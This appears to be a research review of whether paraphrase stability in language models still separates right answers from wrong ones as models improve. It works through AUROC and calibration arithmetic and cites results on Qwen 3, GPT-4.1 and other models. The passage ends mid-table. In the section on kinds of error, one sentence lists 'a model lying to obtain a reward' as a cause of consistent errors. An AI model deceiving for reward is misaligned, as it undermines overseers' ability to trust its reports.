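# Whether paraphrase stability still separates right from wrong answers as AI models improve

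## What does it mean for paraphrase stability to separate right from wrong answers?

An AI language model's answer to a question can depend on the question's wording as well as its meaning. Paraphrase stability, also called consistency or robustness, is the extent to which a model gives the same answer to reworded versions of one question. Anyone can check whether two answers match without knowing which is right, so researchers have looked to stability as a sign of correctness when nobody can mark the answers.

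Suppose we ask two models "What is the capital of Australia?" and three rewordings: "Which city is Australia's capital?", "Australia has its capital in which city?" and "Name the city that serves as the capital of Australia." One model answers Canberra all four times, and the other answers Sydney, Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne. A simple stability score is the share of a model's answers that match its most common answer. The first model scores 4 out of 4, or 1.00, and the second scores 2 out of 4, or 0.50. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) calls this score the mode share.

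The same four answers score lower on other measures. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, calculate the share of pairs of wordings that get the same answer. The wavering model has one such pair out of six, so it scores 0.17. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, count a question as stable only if every version gets the same answer, so the wavering model scores 0.

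The score also depends on what counts as "the same answer". On factual questions, Faghih and colleagues grade each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and measure how much the grades agree. Sydney and Melbourne are both graded incorrect, so the wavering model's score rises to 0.75. Grading also requires an answer key, which is the set of reference answers used to mark a model on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions). A score built on grades can describe a model's behaviour, but someone without the key can't calculate it.

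The rewordings have to keep the meaning of the question, or the model would be right to change its answer. Faghih and colleagues had one model write the paraphrases, threw out near copies, and kept only those that passed two automatic checks for equivalence. Human annotators agreed with the checks on 92 to 98 per cent of about 1,250 pairs. A stability test can still flag correct answers as wrong when a question has several right answers. In an example from Elazar and colleagues, a model names Albania as Greece's neighbour in one wording and Bulgaria in another, and both answers are correct.

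### Why stability might indicate knowledge

A person who knows a fact can usually state it however the question is worded. *From Form(s) to Meaning* (Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes, 2024) gives the example of a colleague fluent in French and English, whom we would expect to judge a statement the same way in either language. Independent guesses, however, would rarely match when there are many possible answers. Faghih and colleagues point out that even for a question as easy as the capital of France, a model that knows only that the answer is a city has thousands of candidates. If a model gives the same answer to four wordings of a question, it more plausibly learned that answer in training than arrived at it each time by luck.

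A model may have learned something false, however, and repeat it across paraphrases. Elazar and colleagues gave BERT, an early language model, three sentences to complete about who created Yahoo! Messenger, and it answered "Microsoft" each time. Ohmer and colleagues argue that a repeated error is better evidence than a repeated correct answer that the model's answer doesn't depend on wording, because a model may learn a correct answer separately for each form of a question but is less likely to learn the same mistake twice. On this view, stability is evidence that a model holds an answer. To infer that the answer is true, one must also assume that the answers a model holds are mostly true. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) identifies this assumption in many error-detection methods, which treat repeated answers as more likely to be correct.

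Paraphrase stability appeals to supervisors because someone who cannot judge which of two answers is right can often see that they differ. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, note that checking consistency relies less on outside knowledge than checking correctness. Checking consistency also doesn't require access to a model's internal workings or its own report of how confident it is. A supervisor could therefore set a stability threshold, trust the answers that reach it, and send the rest to an expert. The trusted answers form the accepted set, and the scheme's value depends on what share of them are right.

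### A worked example

Suppose we ask a model ten questions, each in four wordings, and take its most frequent answer to each question as its final answer. Suppose we also have an answer key, which shows that six of the final answers are right and four are wrong.

| Stability score | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.50 | 1 | 2 | 33% |

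The wrong answer with a score of 1.00 is a stable error, meaning the model repeats it across all the rewordings. The other three are unstable errors, which change when the wording does. A supervisor who accepts only scores of 1.00 gets five answers, of which 80 per cent are right, compared with 60 per cent overall. Lowering the threshold to 0.75 raises the number of accepted answers to seven but reduces the share that are right to 71 per cent.

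Discrimination is how well a score ranks a model's right answers above its wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. Each of the four right answers at 1.00 scores higher than three wrong answers and ties with one, which gives 3.5 points each and 14 in total. The right answer at 0.75 scores higher than two wrong answers, ties with one and scores lower than one, for 2.5 points. The right answer at 0.50 ties with two and scores lower than two, for 1 point. The total is 17.5 out of 24, an AUROC of 0.73. If a score has only two values, stable and unstable, AUROC is 0.5 plus half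 the difference between the stable share of right answers and the stable share of wrong ones. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) derives this relation for a related signal.

Calibration is a different property. It describes how closely a confidence score matches the share of answers with that score that are right. The model in the table is overconfident at every level, since answers with a score of 1.00 are right 80 per cent of the time and answers with a score of 0.75 are right only half the time. The expected calibration error is the average gap between score and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers at each level, and here it is 0.20.

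A score can be well calibrated but rank answers poorly, or the reverse. Subtracting 0.2 from every score in the table reduces the calibration error to 0.02 but leaves AUROC at 0.73, because the order of the answers does not change. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about a model that inflates all its confidences equally. Giving every answer a score of 0.60 instead would make calibration perfect, since six in ten are right, but every pair would tie and AUROC would fall to 0.5. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this degenerate case. Agreement scores are also coarse (four wordings allow only four values), which is one reason *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) evaluates them by ranking and not by calibration.

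### Stable models, stable answers and probabilities

The statement that stability goes with correctness can mean several things, and evidence for one of them often passes for evidence of another.

One possible meaning is that more stable models are more accurate. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested nine models on six datasets, presenting each question in 24 versions that differed in wording, in the examples supplied, in settings and in stray characters. A model's performance on a dataset explained 92.4 per cent of the variance in its stability there. This strong relation is between averages, so it doesn't show which of a model's answers are right. For example, a model might get 90 of 100 questions right and answer 90 of them stably. If these are the same 90 questions, stability picks out the right answers perfectly. But with the same averages, all ten errors could be stable and ten of the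 right answers unstable. Every unstable answer would then be right, accepting only the stable answers would give a set that is 89 per cent right, and AUROC would be 0.44, slightly worse than guessing.

It may mean that a model's stable answers are more likely to be right than its unstable ones. This property is called discrimination, and a supervisor needs it to sort answers. Ohmer and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, was always more consistent across rewordings and translations on questions it had answered correctly than on those it had got wrong. They measured how stable right and wrong answers were, whereas a supervisor needs to know how likely stable and unstable answers are to be right. If right answers are more often stable than wrong ones, then stable answers are also more often right than unstable ones. The size of the difference does not carry over, however, because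 the share of accepted answers that are right also depends on the model's overall accuracy.

Or it may mean that a stability score equals the probability of being right, so that answers scoring 0.9 are right nine times in ten. Wu and colleagues measured both ranking and calibration, averaging over 16 models. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, paraphrase stability had an AUROC of 0.77 and a calibration error of 0.41. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, it ranked answers less well (AUROC 0.63) but was better calibrated (error 0.27). A supervisor could use the SimpleQA scores to decide which answers to check first, but would be badly misled by reading them as probabilities.

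Elazar and colleagues included a baseline that ignores the subject of the question and always gives the most common answer for that type of fact. It is 100 per cent consistent but 23.1 per cent accurate, which shows that highly stable answers can still be mostly wrong. Because all its answers have the same stability score, stability cannot rank the right ones above the wrong ones.

### Early findings

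The first studies tested models far weaker than current ones. Elazar and colleagues wrote 328 sentence patterns covering 38 types of fact, such as which network first showed a television series, and had BERT and related models fill in the missing word. The best model gave the same answer to both patterns in 61.1 per cent of pairs, even though the researchers restricted it to a list of suitable answers. Stability was loosely linked to knowledge. BERT's large version gave matching answers in 65.2 per cent of pairs where at least one pattern produced the right answer, and in 48.1 per cent of pairs where neither did.

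*Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency* (Raj, Rosati and Majumdar, 2022) tested free-form answers instead of single words, using paraphrased questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tempts models to repeat common human falsehoods. Within OPT, a family of openly available models, larger versions tended to be more stable but less accurate. For the largest OPT model tested, meaning-based stability scores had slightly negative correlations with accuracy, from −0.09 to −0.25. *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) extended the work to more models and again found that stability rose with size but did not correlate with accuracy.

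These experiments provide limited evidence about other questions, because models would be expected to make confident, repeated mistakes on TruthfulQA, and because both teams estimated accuracy crudely, from the similarity between an answer's text and the reference answers. The 2023 results also include a difference between models that is not reflected in the overall conclusion. For OPT with 6.7 billion parameters, the stability score was lower among accurate answers (19.7) than among all answers (24.4). For text-davinci-003, a much stronger OpenAI model, it was higher among accurate answers (60.4 against 53.9).

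### Rewording and resampling

Much of the evidence about repeated answers comes from asking a model the identical question several times, without paraphrasing it. The answers can differ because a language model normally picks each next piece of text at random according to probabilities, with a setting called temperature controlling how much randomness there is. Resampling agreement, which many papers call self-consistency, is how consistently a model gives the same answer across these repeats. Tan and colleagues use it to define stable errors. They take the answer a model gives with the randomness switched off, draw 15 random samples, and count an error as stable only if all 16 responses mean the same thing.

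Faghih and colleagues instead switch off the randomness throughout, so that only the wording can change an answer. They describe their approach as complementary to repeated sampling, not directly comparable with it.

A model can answer consistently when a question is repeated but much less consistently when it is paraphrased. Ohmer and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to name Olympic medallists in downhill skiing. It gave the same answer 88.9 per cent of the time when they repeated the question word for word, and 61.5 per cent of the time when they paraphrased it. In 2023 experiments by Raj and colleagues, text-davinci-003 scored 82.1 for consistency when the question stayed the same and the temperature varied, and 53.9 when the wording varied.

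In *When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026), three models selected genes from a fixed table of statistical results, and each returned nearly identical lists over ten runs of the same prompt. But when Riasat reworded a request for the top 20 genes, the two lists from Google's Gemini 3 had an overlap of only 0.08, on a scale where 1 means identical lists. One wording put slightly more emphasis on statistical significance and the other on the size of the effect, so part of the change may be a reasonable response to a different instruction. Agreement between runs also didn't guarantee correctness. In another ranking task, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same output every time, but it contained none of the genes in the statistical reference.

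Resampling may therefore overestimate how many errors are stable under rewording, because some mistakes that persist across fifteen repetitions would change when the question is paraphrased. The choice of test seems to matter less for ranking answers. Wu and colleagues ran both tests on the same 16 models, and resampling agreement had the higher average AUROC on all six benchmarks, but never by more than 0.034. Resampling results are thus a reasonable first guide to how well paraphrase stability separates right from wrong answers, but they don't reliably indicate how many answers will be stable.

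## How can a signal weaken when nearly every answer is stable?

If a model gives stable answers to 99 of every 100 questions, checking stability flags only one answer in a hundred. The signal can still work well if the few unstable answers are mostly wrong. Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows when it works and when it fails.

### AUROC for a stable/unstable flag

Suppose stability is a flag with two values, stable (the same answer to every rewording) and unstable. Let s1 be the share of the model's right answers that are stable, and s0 the share of its wrong answers that are stable. AUROC compares a random right answer with a random wrong one, which gives these possibilities:

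| Right answer | Wrong answer | Chance | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Unstable | s1 × (1 − s0) | 1 |
| Stable | Stable | s1 × s0 | ½ |
| Unstable | Unstable | (1 − s1) × (1 − s0) | ½ |
| Unstable | Stable | (1 − s1) × s0 | 0 |

Multiplying each chance by its credit and adding up gives the relation from the first section:

AUROC = 0.5 + (s1 − s0)/2.

The flag is no better than guessing when right and wrong answers are stable equally often, and perfect when every right answer is stable and no wrong one is. In the ten-question example, four of the six right answers and one of the four wrong ones scored 1.00. Counting only those five answers as stable gives an AUROC of 0.71, close to the 0.73 from the full score.

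Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, proves the same result in terms of medical tests, where AUROC is the average of sensitivity (here s1) and specificity (here 1 − s0). Muschelli warns that the result depends on giving half credit for ties. Without that credit, AUROC is the product of sensitivity and specificity, and Muschelli's example data give 0.36 instead of 0.60. Two commands in the statistics program Stata differ in this way, so AUROC figures from different studies are comparable only if the studies treat ties the same way.

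In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) report counts for two recent models on finance questions. Their counts give an s1 of 0.93, an s0 of 0.60 and an AUROC of 0.66, though they also altered the questions in ways other than paraphrasing.

### High stability with a working signal

The formula does not include overall stability. Suppose a model answers 10,000 questions and gets 99 per cent right, with an s1 of 0.999 and an s0 of 0.2. About 9,890 of its 9,900 right answers are stable, and so are 20 of its 100 wrong ones. Overall stability is 99.1 per cent, yet AUROC is 0.90. Of the 90 unstable answers, 80 are wrong. A supervisor who sends those 90 to an expert catches four fifths of the errors and cuts the error rate among accepted answers from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent.

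As in the earlier 100-question example, the same averages could also occur with a worthless signal. If all 90 unstable answers were right, AUROC would be just under 0.50. Overall stability is a poor guide to s0 in an accurate model because so few of the answers are wrong. Here only 1 per cent are wrong, so even a change in s0 from 0 to 1 would move overall stability by only one percentage point.

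### When errors outnumber unstable answers

High stability does limit the signal when a model gives more wrong answers than unstable ones. Let u be the share of all answers that are unstable and e the share that are wrong. Instability can flag at most u/e of the errors, because the errors it flags are all unstable answers.

If 1 per cent of answers are unstable and 5 per cent are wrong, flagging unstable answers can catch at most a fifth of the errors. At least four fifths of the errors are stable, so s0 is at least 0.8. Even if every unstable answer were wrong, AUROC would be only 0.60, and the error rate among accepted answers would fall from 5 per cent to about 4.

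In the 99-per-cent example, u was 0.9 per cent and e was 1 per cent, so the flag could catch at most 90 per cent of errors, and it caught 80 per cent. This limit matters only if u is smaller than e, which happens when a model's answers become stable faster than they become right. A supervisor can measure u by rewording questions, but needs an answer key or an outside estimate for e.

### Two kinds of error

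Stable and unstable errors may have different causes, so it helps to count them separately when examining how a model changes as it improves. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* gives the example of a model asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets. Given the identical question each time, the model sometimes names the right variant and sometimes a wrong one. The paper calls such arbitrary errors confabulations and distinguishes them from consistent errors that come from false training data, systematic failures of reasoning, or a model lying to obtain a reward.

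More training might remove guesswork without correcting false beliefs. In the extreme case shown in the table below, right answers become more stable and unstable errors fall from 30 per cent of questions to 2 per cent, while stable errors stay at 5 per cent. Tan and colleagues saw roughly this pattern in errors across model sizes when they resampled answers.

| | Weaker model | Middle model | Stronger model |
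|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable errors, share of questions | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Stable errors, share of questions | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Accuracy | 65% | 85% | 93% |
| s1 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| s0 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Overall stability | 63.5% | 84.9% | 96.1% |
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Error rate in the accepted set | 7.9% | 5.9% | 5.2% |

Both models make stable errors on the same 5 per cent of questions. The stronger model's s0 is higher because it makes far fewer unstable errors, so stable errors now account for five errors in seven instead of five in 35. AUROC falls because the stronger model no longer makes most of the errors that stability could detect.

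Something similar may happen in machine translation, where developers use automatic scores to find faulty sentences. *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems* (2026) found that the scores seemed worse at separating good sentences from faulty ones when the translation system was better. In Chinese-to-English translation, the AUROC of one scoring system, CometKiwi, ranged from 0.66 to 0.79 across three translation systems.

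### A weaker signal and a safer accepted set

AUROC falls in the table, but so does the error rate in the accepted set. Both can happen because the accepted set depends on the model's accuracy as well as on the signal. In terms of odds,

odds that a stable answer is right = odds that any answer is right × s1/s0.

For the weaker model, the odds that an answer is right are 65 to 35, or 1.9 to 1. Stability multiplies them by 6.3, which gives 11.7 right answers for every wrong one in the accepted set. The stronger model starts from odds of 13.3 to 1. Stability multiplies them by only 1.4, but the accepted set still has 18.2 right answers for every wrong one, because the starting odds rose by a larger factor than the multiplier fell.

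Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, criticise AUROC for this reason: it measures how well a score ranks answers but ignores how many are wrong to begin with. They propose a measure that combines the two:

(1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ × (1 − accuracy)².

This risk measure is half the chance that, when two answers are drawn at random, both are wrong or one is wrong and ranks above the right one. Lower is better, and the measure falls from 0.089 for the weaker model to 0.026 for the stronger. Ranking answers at random would give 0.175 and 0.035, so ranking them by stability cuts the risk by about half for the weaker model and a quarter for the stronger.

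The conflict arises only between models of different accuracy. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that if two models are equally accurate and one ranks its answers at least as well at every threshold, that model's accepted set is also at least as good at every size. This no longer follows when their accuracies differ, and comparing the models by AUROC can then mislead.

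Which figure matters depends on how the signal is used. A hospital or company that acts on the accepted answers cares about their error rate, and on the same questions it should prefer the stronger model. The stronger model also gives it more answers to use, since 96 per cent pass the threshold instead of 64 per cent.

An auditor who uses instability to find mistakes misses a larger share of them with the stronger model. Checking the unstable answers uncovers 86 per cent of all errors in the weaker model but 29 per cent in the stronger one, and stability doesn't help locate the rest. The checking is still efficient. Out of 10,000 questions, the stronger model gives 386 unstable answers, of which 200 are wrong, whereas 386 answers picked at random would contain about 27 errors. To find more errors, the auditor would then have to read about 19 stable answers for each one.

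Someone deciding whether to pay for the extra rewordings would compare the filter with trusting every answer. The filter lowers the error rate by 27 percentage points for the weaker model and by less than 2 for the stronger. Part of that difference arises because the stronger model has fewer errors to remove. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports a similar effect in the gains from a majority vote over eight samples. On a set of mathematics problems, models that reason step by step gained 1.1 points and the others 3.5, but both groups gained about a quarter of the most they could have. In the invented example, the filter still helps the stronger model less when measured as a share of its errors. It removes about a quarter of the stronger model's error rate and more than three quarters of the weaker model's.

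A stronger model's accepted answers are not always more likely to be right. Suppose some unstable errors became stable, so that stable errors rose from 5 per cent of questions to 8 per cent while unstable errors fell to 2 per cent. The model would be wrong on 10 per cent of questions instead of 35 per cent, but 8.3 per cent of its accepted answers would be wrong, compared with 7.9 per cent for the weaker model. The two models' accepted answers would have the same error rate if stable errors rose to about 7.6 per cent of questions.

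*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* describes two real image classifiers, where the more accurate one does worse when a user requires high reliability.

The 2023 paper reports that EfficientNet-V2-XL is more accurate overall than ViT-B/32-SAM, but at no threshold does it get more than 95 per cent of its accepted images right. ViT-B/32-SAM does so whenever it accepts fewer than half of the images.

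### If stable errors shrink too

The fall in AUROC depends on the assumption that stable errors stay at 5 per cent of questions. The table compares that assumption with two alternatives, one in which stable errors halve and one in which they shrink as fast as unstable errors, to a third of 1 per cent. In every column, unstable errors have fallen to 2 per cent and s1 has risen to 0.98.

| Stronger model | Stable errors stay at 5% | Stable errors halve to 2.5% | Stable errors fall to 0.33% |
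|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93% | 95.5% | 97.7% |
| s0 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Overall stability | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.0% |
| AUROC | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Error rate in the accepted set | 5.2% | 2.6% | 0.3% |

When both kinds of error shrink at the same rate, s0 stays at the weaker model's 0.14. Discrimination improves slightly, from 0.88 to 0.92, because right answers have become more stable. Overall stability is almost identical in the three columns, so nobody could tell these models apart by how often their answers change.

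The change in AUROC therefore depends mainly on s0, which depends only on the ratio of stable to unstable errors. Once most right answers are stable, s1 has little room to rise and offset a rise in s0. From 0.90, s1 can rise by at most 0.10, which would add 0.05 to AUROC, while s0 could rise from 0.14 to 1, which would subtract 0.43.

### Ties at the top of a graded score

A score with several levels, such as the share of wordings that produce the most common answer, can have the same problem. If a right and a wrong answer both score 1.00, they tie, and the pair gets half credit, just as it does with a two-valued flag. In the stronger model from the first comparison, 70 per cent of right–wrong pairs tie at 1.00 (0.98 × 0.71).

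The extra levels can help only with pairs in which both answers are unstable. The flag gives each of these pairs half credit, and a graded score could at best rank them all correctly, so it can add at most ½ × (1 − s1) × (1 − s0) to AUROC. This limit is 0.043 for the weaker model but only 0.003 for the stronger one, which has hardly any such pairs.

*Semantic Energy* (2025) measures the effect of ties, though with repeated sampling instead of paraphrases. It tests semantic entropy, a score of how widely a model's sampled answers spread over different meanings. When all of the sampled answers to a question from Qwen3-8B, an openly available model, had the same meaning, the score was always zero, so its AUROC on those questions was exactly 0.50. Only 56 per cent of those answers were right on one set of questions and 75 per cent on another.

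Asking each question in more wordings can break some ties. If each new wording has an independent 10 per cent chance of changing an answer, the answer stays the same across four wordings 66 per cent of the time, but across twenty only 12 per cent of the time. A test with few wordings therefore counts some fragile errors as stable. More wordings would lower s0, but they would also lower s1 if some right answers are fragile, and they would not expose errors that the model repeats in every wording.

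### Estimating s0 from few errors

Good models make few mistakes, so a benchmark provides little evidence about s0. On a 200-question test, the stronger model in the example would make 14 errors, ten of them stable. The number of stable errors could easily be eight or twelve by chance, which would change AUROC from 0.63 to 0.70 or 0.56. A model with 99 per cent accuracy would make about ten errors on 1,000 questions, and each error that moved from stable to unstable would raise AUROC by 0.05.

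*Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (Pollet and McDermott, 2026) uses a rule of thumb for scores in general that the standard error of AUROC is at most about 1/(2√N), where N is the number of cases in the smaller group. This limit is about 0.079 with 40 cases and 0.041 with 150. Collecting 150 errors takes about 430 questions from the weaker model, 2,100 from the stronger one and 15,000 from a model that is 99 per cent accurate. *Resolving power* (2023) also shows that the standard error is especially large when the rarer group makes up only 1 per cent of cases. Even a modest test can detect a large drop like the one from 0.88 to 0.63, but a difference of 0.05 between two strong models may be noise.

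The definition of an inconsistent error can matter as much as the number of errors. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) measures the share of a model's total error that comes from variation between its answers rather than from a systematic tendency towards a wrong one. This share, like s0, can rise while total error falls. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that when a model's most common answer to a question is right, this calculation counts all the error on that question as inconsistency, however rarely the model is wrong. In two of the model families re-examined there, the original measure was higher for the largest model than for the smallest, while four alternative measures were lower.

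Counting only wrong final answers avoids this side effect. If a model usually answers a question correctly but gets one wording wrong, that lowers s1 and does not change s0. To measure how s0 changes as models improve, a study would have to give weaker and stronger models the same questions and rewordings, and count each model's stable and unstable errors.

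## Do stronger models answer more stably?

In the invented example, the model's answers became more stable as it improved. Real models' answers have also become more stable on most tasks researchers have tested, but how stable they are depends heavily on the task. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, gave conflicting answers across rewordings on 8 per cent of competition mathematics problems and 30 per cent of obscure factual questions.

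### Stability follows performance on the task

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that stability closely follows performance, using datasets of very different difficulty. The easiest was IMDB, where a model judges whether a film review is positive or negative, and the hardest was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They drew 100 questions from each dataset and counted an answer as stable only if it was the same in all 24 versions. Their regression line has a slope of 1.05, so when performance is ten points higher, stability tends to be about 10.5 points higher.

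Part of this link is automatic, because a model that is almost always right can only rarely change its answers. To allow for that, the researchers calculated a random baseline, which is how often all 24 answers would agree if a model had the same chance of being right in every version of every question, equal to its overall accuracy. At 97 per cent accuracy, the chance that all 24 are right is 0.97 to the power of 24, or 48 per cent. At 80 per cent accuracy, it is less than 1 per cent.

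Real models were much more stable than this baseline. On IMDB, all nine were between 95 and 97 per cent accurate, and they answered 81 to 94 per cent of the questions identically in every version, against a baseline of 33 to 54 per cent. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, they beat the baseline by 63 percentage points on average. Each model's mistakes were therefore concentrated on certain questions rather than scattered at random across the versions. But a model that repeats its mistakes also beats the baseline, so the gap doesn't show that the stable answers were right.

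Larger models may answer somewhat more stably than smaller ones of similar accuracy. OpenAI's two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, differed by about one point in accuracy on BoolQ, but the larger one was stable on 78 per cent of questions and the smaller one on 56 per cent.

The 24 versions used only two wordings, combined with changes to the examples, noise and temperature. The rewording changed the prompt template for the whole dataset, not the individual questions. The models also had to answer without reasoning, on tasks with a short list of possible answers. The study is good evidence that answers become more stable as a model gets better at a task, but weaker evidence of what happens when someone asks the same question in other words.

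### One model family from small to large

Faghih and colleagues changed only the wording of each question. Their 13 models include six sizes of Qwen 3, Alibaba's open model family, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters (a rough measure of size). The table gives the share of questions on which a model received at least two different grades across the paraphrases. GSM8K consists of school arithmetic word problems, and MATH-500 of harder competition problems.

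| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | TruthfulQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 47.6% | 27.1% | 41.1% | 8.2% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 31.7% | 21.5% | 39.2% | 47.2% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 23.1% | 14.6% | 47.4% | 43.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 20.8% | 9.1% | 31.4% | 35.6% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 17.2% | 6.3% | 26.0% | 38.5% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 16.5% | 12.3% | 25.8% | 35.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.1% | 7.7% | 21.0% | 29.7% |

On GSM8K, conflicts fall with each increase in model size, and most of the fall comes before 8 billion parameters. On MATH-500, conflicts rise between the two largest models, but this may be chance, since the difference is 18 questions against 9. The smallest model looks very stable on SimpleQA only because it declined to answer 90 per cent of the questions, and repeated refusals count as agreement. Among the models that attempt more questions, conflicts fall slowly, from 47 per cent to 35 per cent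 in the largest.

Qwen 3 32B answers 94 per cent of GSM8K questions correctly and 4 per cent of SimpleQA questions, and its stability differs between tasks as one would expect from Ashury-Tahan's results. GPT-4.1 shows the same pattern. It is right on 38 per cent of SimpleQA, 76 per cent of TruthfulQA and 94 per cent of each mathematics set, and its conflicts become rarer in roughly that order.

The direction of the trend is more certain than the exact conflict rates. The paper also reports these rates separately for questions the model got right and wrong in their original wording. Combining those figures gives higher overall rates on GSM8K, about 65 per cent for the smallest Qwen 3 model and 29 per cent for the largest.

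### Hidden changes and faulty paraphrases

Because the grades on factual questions treat all wrong answers alike, a weaker model can look more stable than a stronger one. GPT-4.1 mini has conflicting grades on 18.0 per cent of SimpleQA questions, compared with 29.7 per cent for the full GPT-4.1. But the mini model is wrong on 80 per cent of the questions, and it could give a different wrong answer to each wording of a question and still count as stable.

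For the mathematics problems, Faghih and colleagues also counted each different wrong number as a separate answer. On GSM8K, this raises the chance that two wordings get different results from 23 to 42 per cent for Qwen 3 0.6B, but only from 9 to 11 per cent for Qwen 3 32B. Grading had hidden far more of the small model's instability, so stability improves more with size than the grades indicate. There is no equivalent count for the factual questions. Qwen 3 32B gets 68 per cent of SimpleQA wrong, and grading does not register a change from one wrong answer to another, so its 35 per cent conflict rate is a minimum for how often its answers change.

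Faulty paraphrases bias the figures the other way. Human annotators agreed with the automatic checks least often on GSM8K, at 92.4 per cent. Each question had about eight paraphrases, so if the 7.6 per cent on which they disagreed were all faulty and spread evenly, about half of the questions would have at least one bad paraphrase.

To see which models this affects, the researchers recalculated the mismatch rate using only paraphrases that a second model, GPT-5, also approved. This rate is the share of questions where the result for the original wording differs from the most common result across the paraphrases. On GSM8K, it fell from 3.1 to 2.0 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 4.1 to 2.9 per cent for Qwen 3 32B, but barely changed for GPT-3.5, from 12.7 to 12.8 per cent. Doubtful paraphrases therefore accounted for around a third of the strong models' remaining mismatches, but did not explain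 the weak model's instability.

*FormInv* is a method for checking reworded mathematics benchmarks. In one type of automatic paraphrase that its developers generated, 47 per cent had the wrong meaning. A study that skips such checks may well conclude that strong models are still unstable when the questions are at fault.

### Small models that are stable but wrong

Stability does not simply rise with ability. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) found that the weakest models were not the least stable. They gave 34 models about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, each in its original wording and five paraphrases, with the four options always in the same order. On average, a model chose the same option in all six wordings for 70 to 85 per cent of the questions, depending on the benchmark.

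The researchers then compared accuracy with consistency, treating each model's result on each benchmark as one data point. Higher accuracy tended to come with higher consistency among models with 16 to 150 billion parameters (correlation +0.79), but with lower consistency among models of up to 15 billion (−0.51).

Models that give a constant answer explain part of the negative figure. Six of the small models have almost identical accuracies on every benchmark, such as 22 per cent on one, 25 on another and 23 on a third, even though they come from different developers and range from about half a billion to 12 billion parameters. The most likely explanation is that each kept choosing the same option number whatever the question. A model that does this is perfectly stable but right only about a quarter of the time, much like the baseline in Elazar's study that always gave the most common answer.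 Lunardi and colleagues suggest that weak models may repeat an answer because they understand little of the question.

Those six make up about a quarter of the small models, and they have the lowest accuracy and the highest consistency. They pull the correlation down, so −0.51 poorly describes the small models that do respond to the question. The graph as a whole is U-shaped, with stability high among models that ignore the question, lower among those that partly understand it, and high again among those that usually get it right.

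Like Ashury-Tahan's result, both correlations compare models, not answers within a single model, so they don't show whether the unstable answers were the wrong ones. The +0.79 is also based on only about eight of the 34 models, those in the larger group.

### The effect of long reasoning

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Faghih and colleagues ran the Qwen 3 models with and without this reasoning, and its effect depended on the kind of question. The table shows mismatch rates for the largest model.

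| Benchmark | Without long reasoning | With long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| MATH-500 | 6.2% | 2.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 13.7% | 9.5% |
| SimpleQA | 15.0% | 20.5% |

The 8-billion and 14-billion models followed the same pattern, with fewer mismatches on the first three benchmarks and more on SimpleQA. This is probably because a model can reach the same answer to a mathematics problem by several routes, but can't reason its way to a date or name it never learned. Longer reasoning may then only give it more chances to guess differently. The comparison isn't exact because the researchers dropped answers on which their automatic graders disagreed, leaving 840 SimpleQA questions with reasoning and 1,024 without.

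Other studies find mixed effects. When Lunardi and colleagues had models produce five chains of reasoning and take a majority vote, consistency across paraphrases fell by about 7 per cent. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested vision-language models as reward models, which score how well a recorded sequence of actions carries out a written instruction. Reasoning made OpenAI's GPT-5.1 less sensitive to the wording of the instruction but Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 more sensitive.

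### Studies that find larger or better models less stable

In *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026), de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues make the most direct claim that larger models are less stable. They gave seven models 19 problems from science, mathematics and economics, each in eight versions, and concluded that stability falls with size within model families. Their stability rates support this in only one of three families.

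| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (30B and 235B) | 79.6% | 69.7% |
| Hermes 4 (70B and 405B) | 50.7% | 67.1% |
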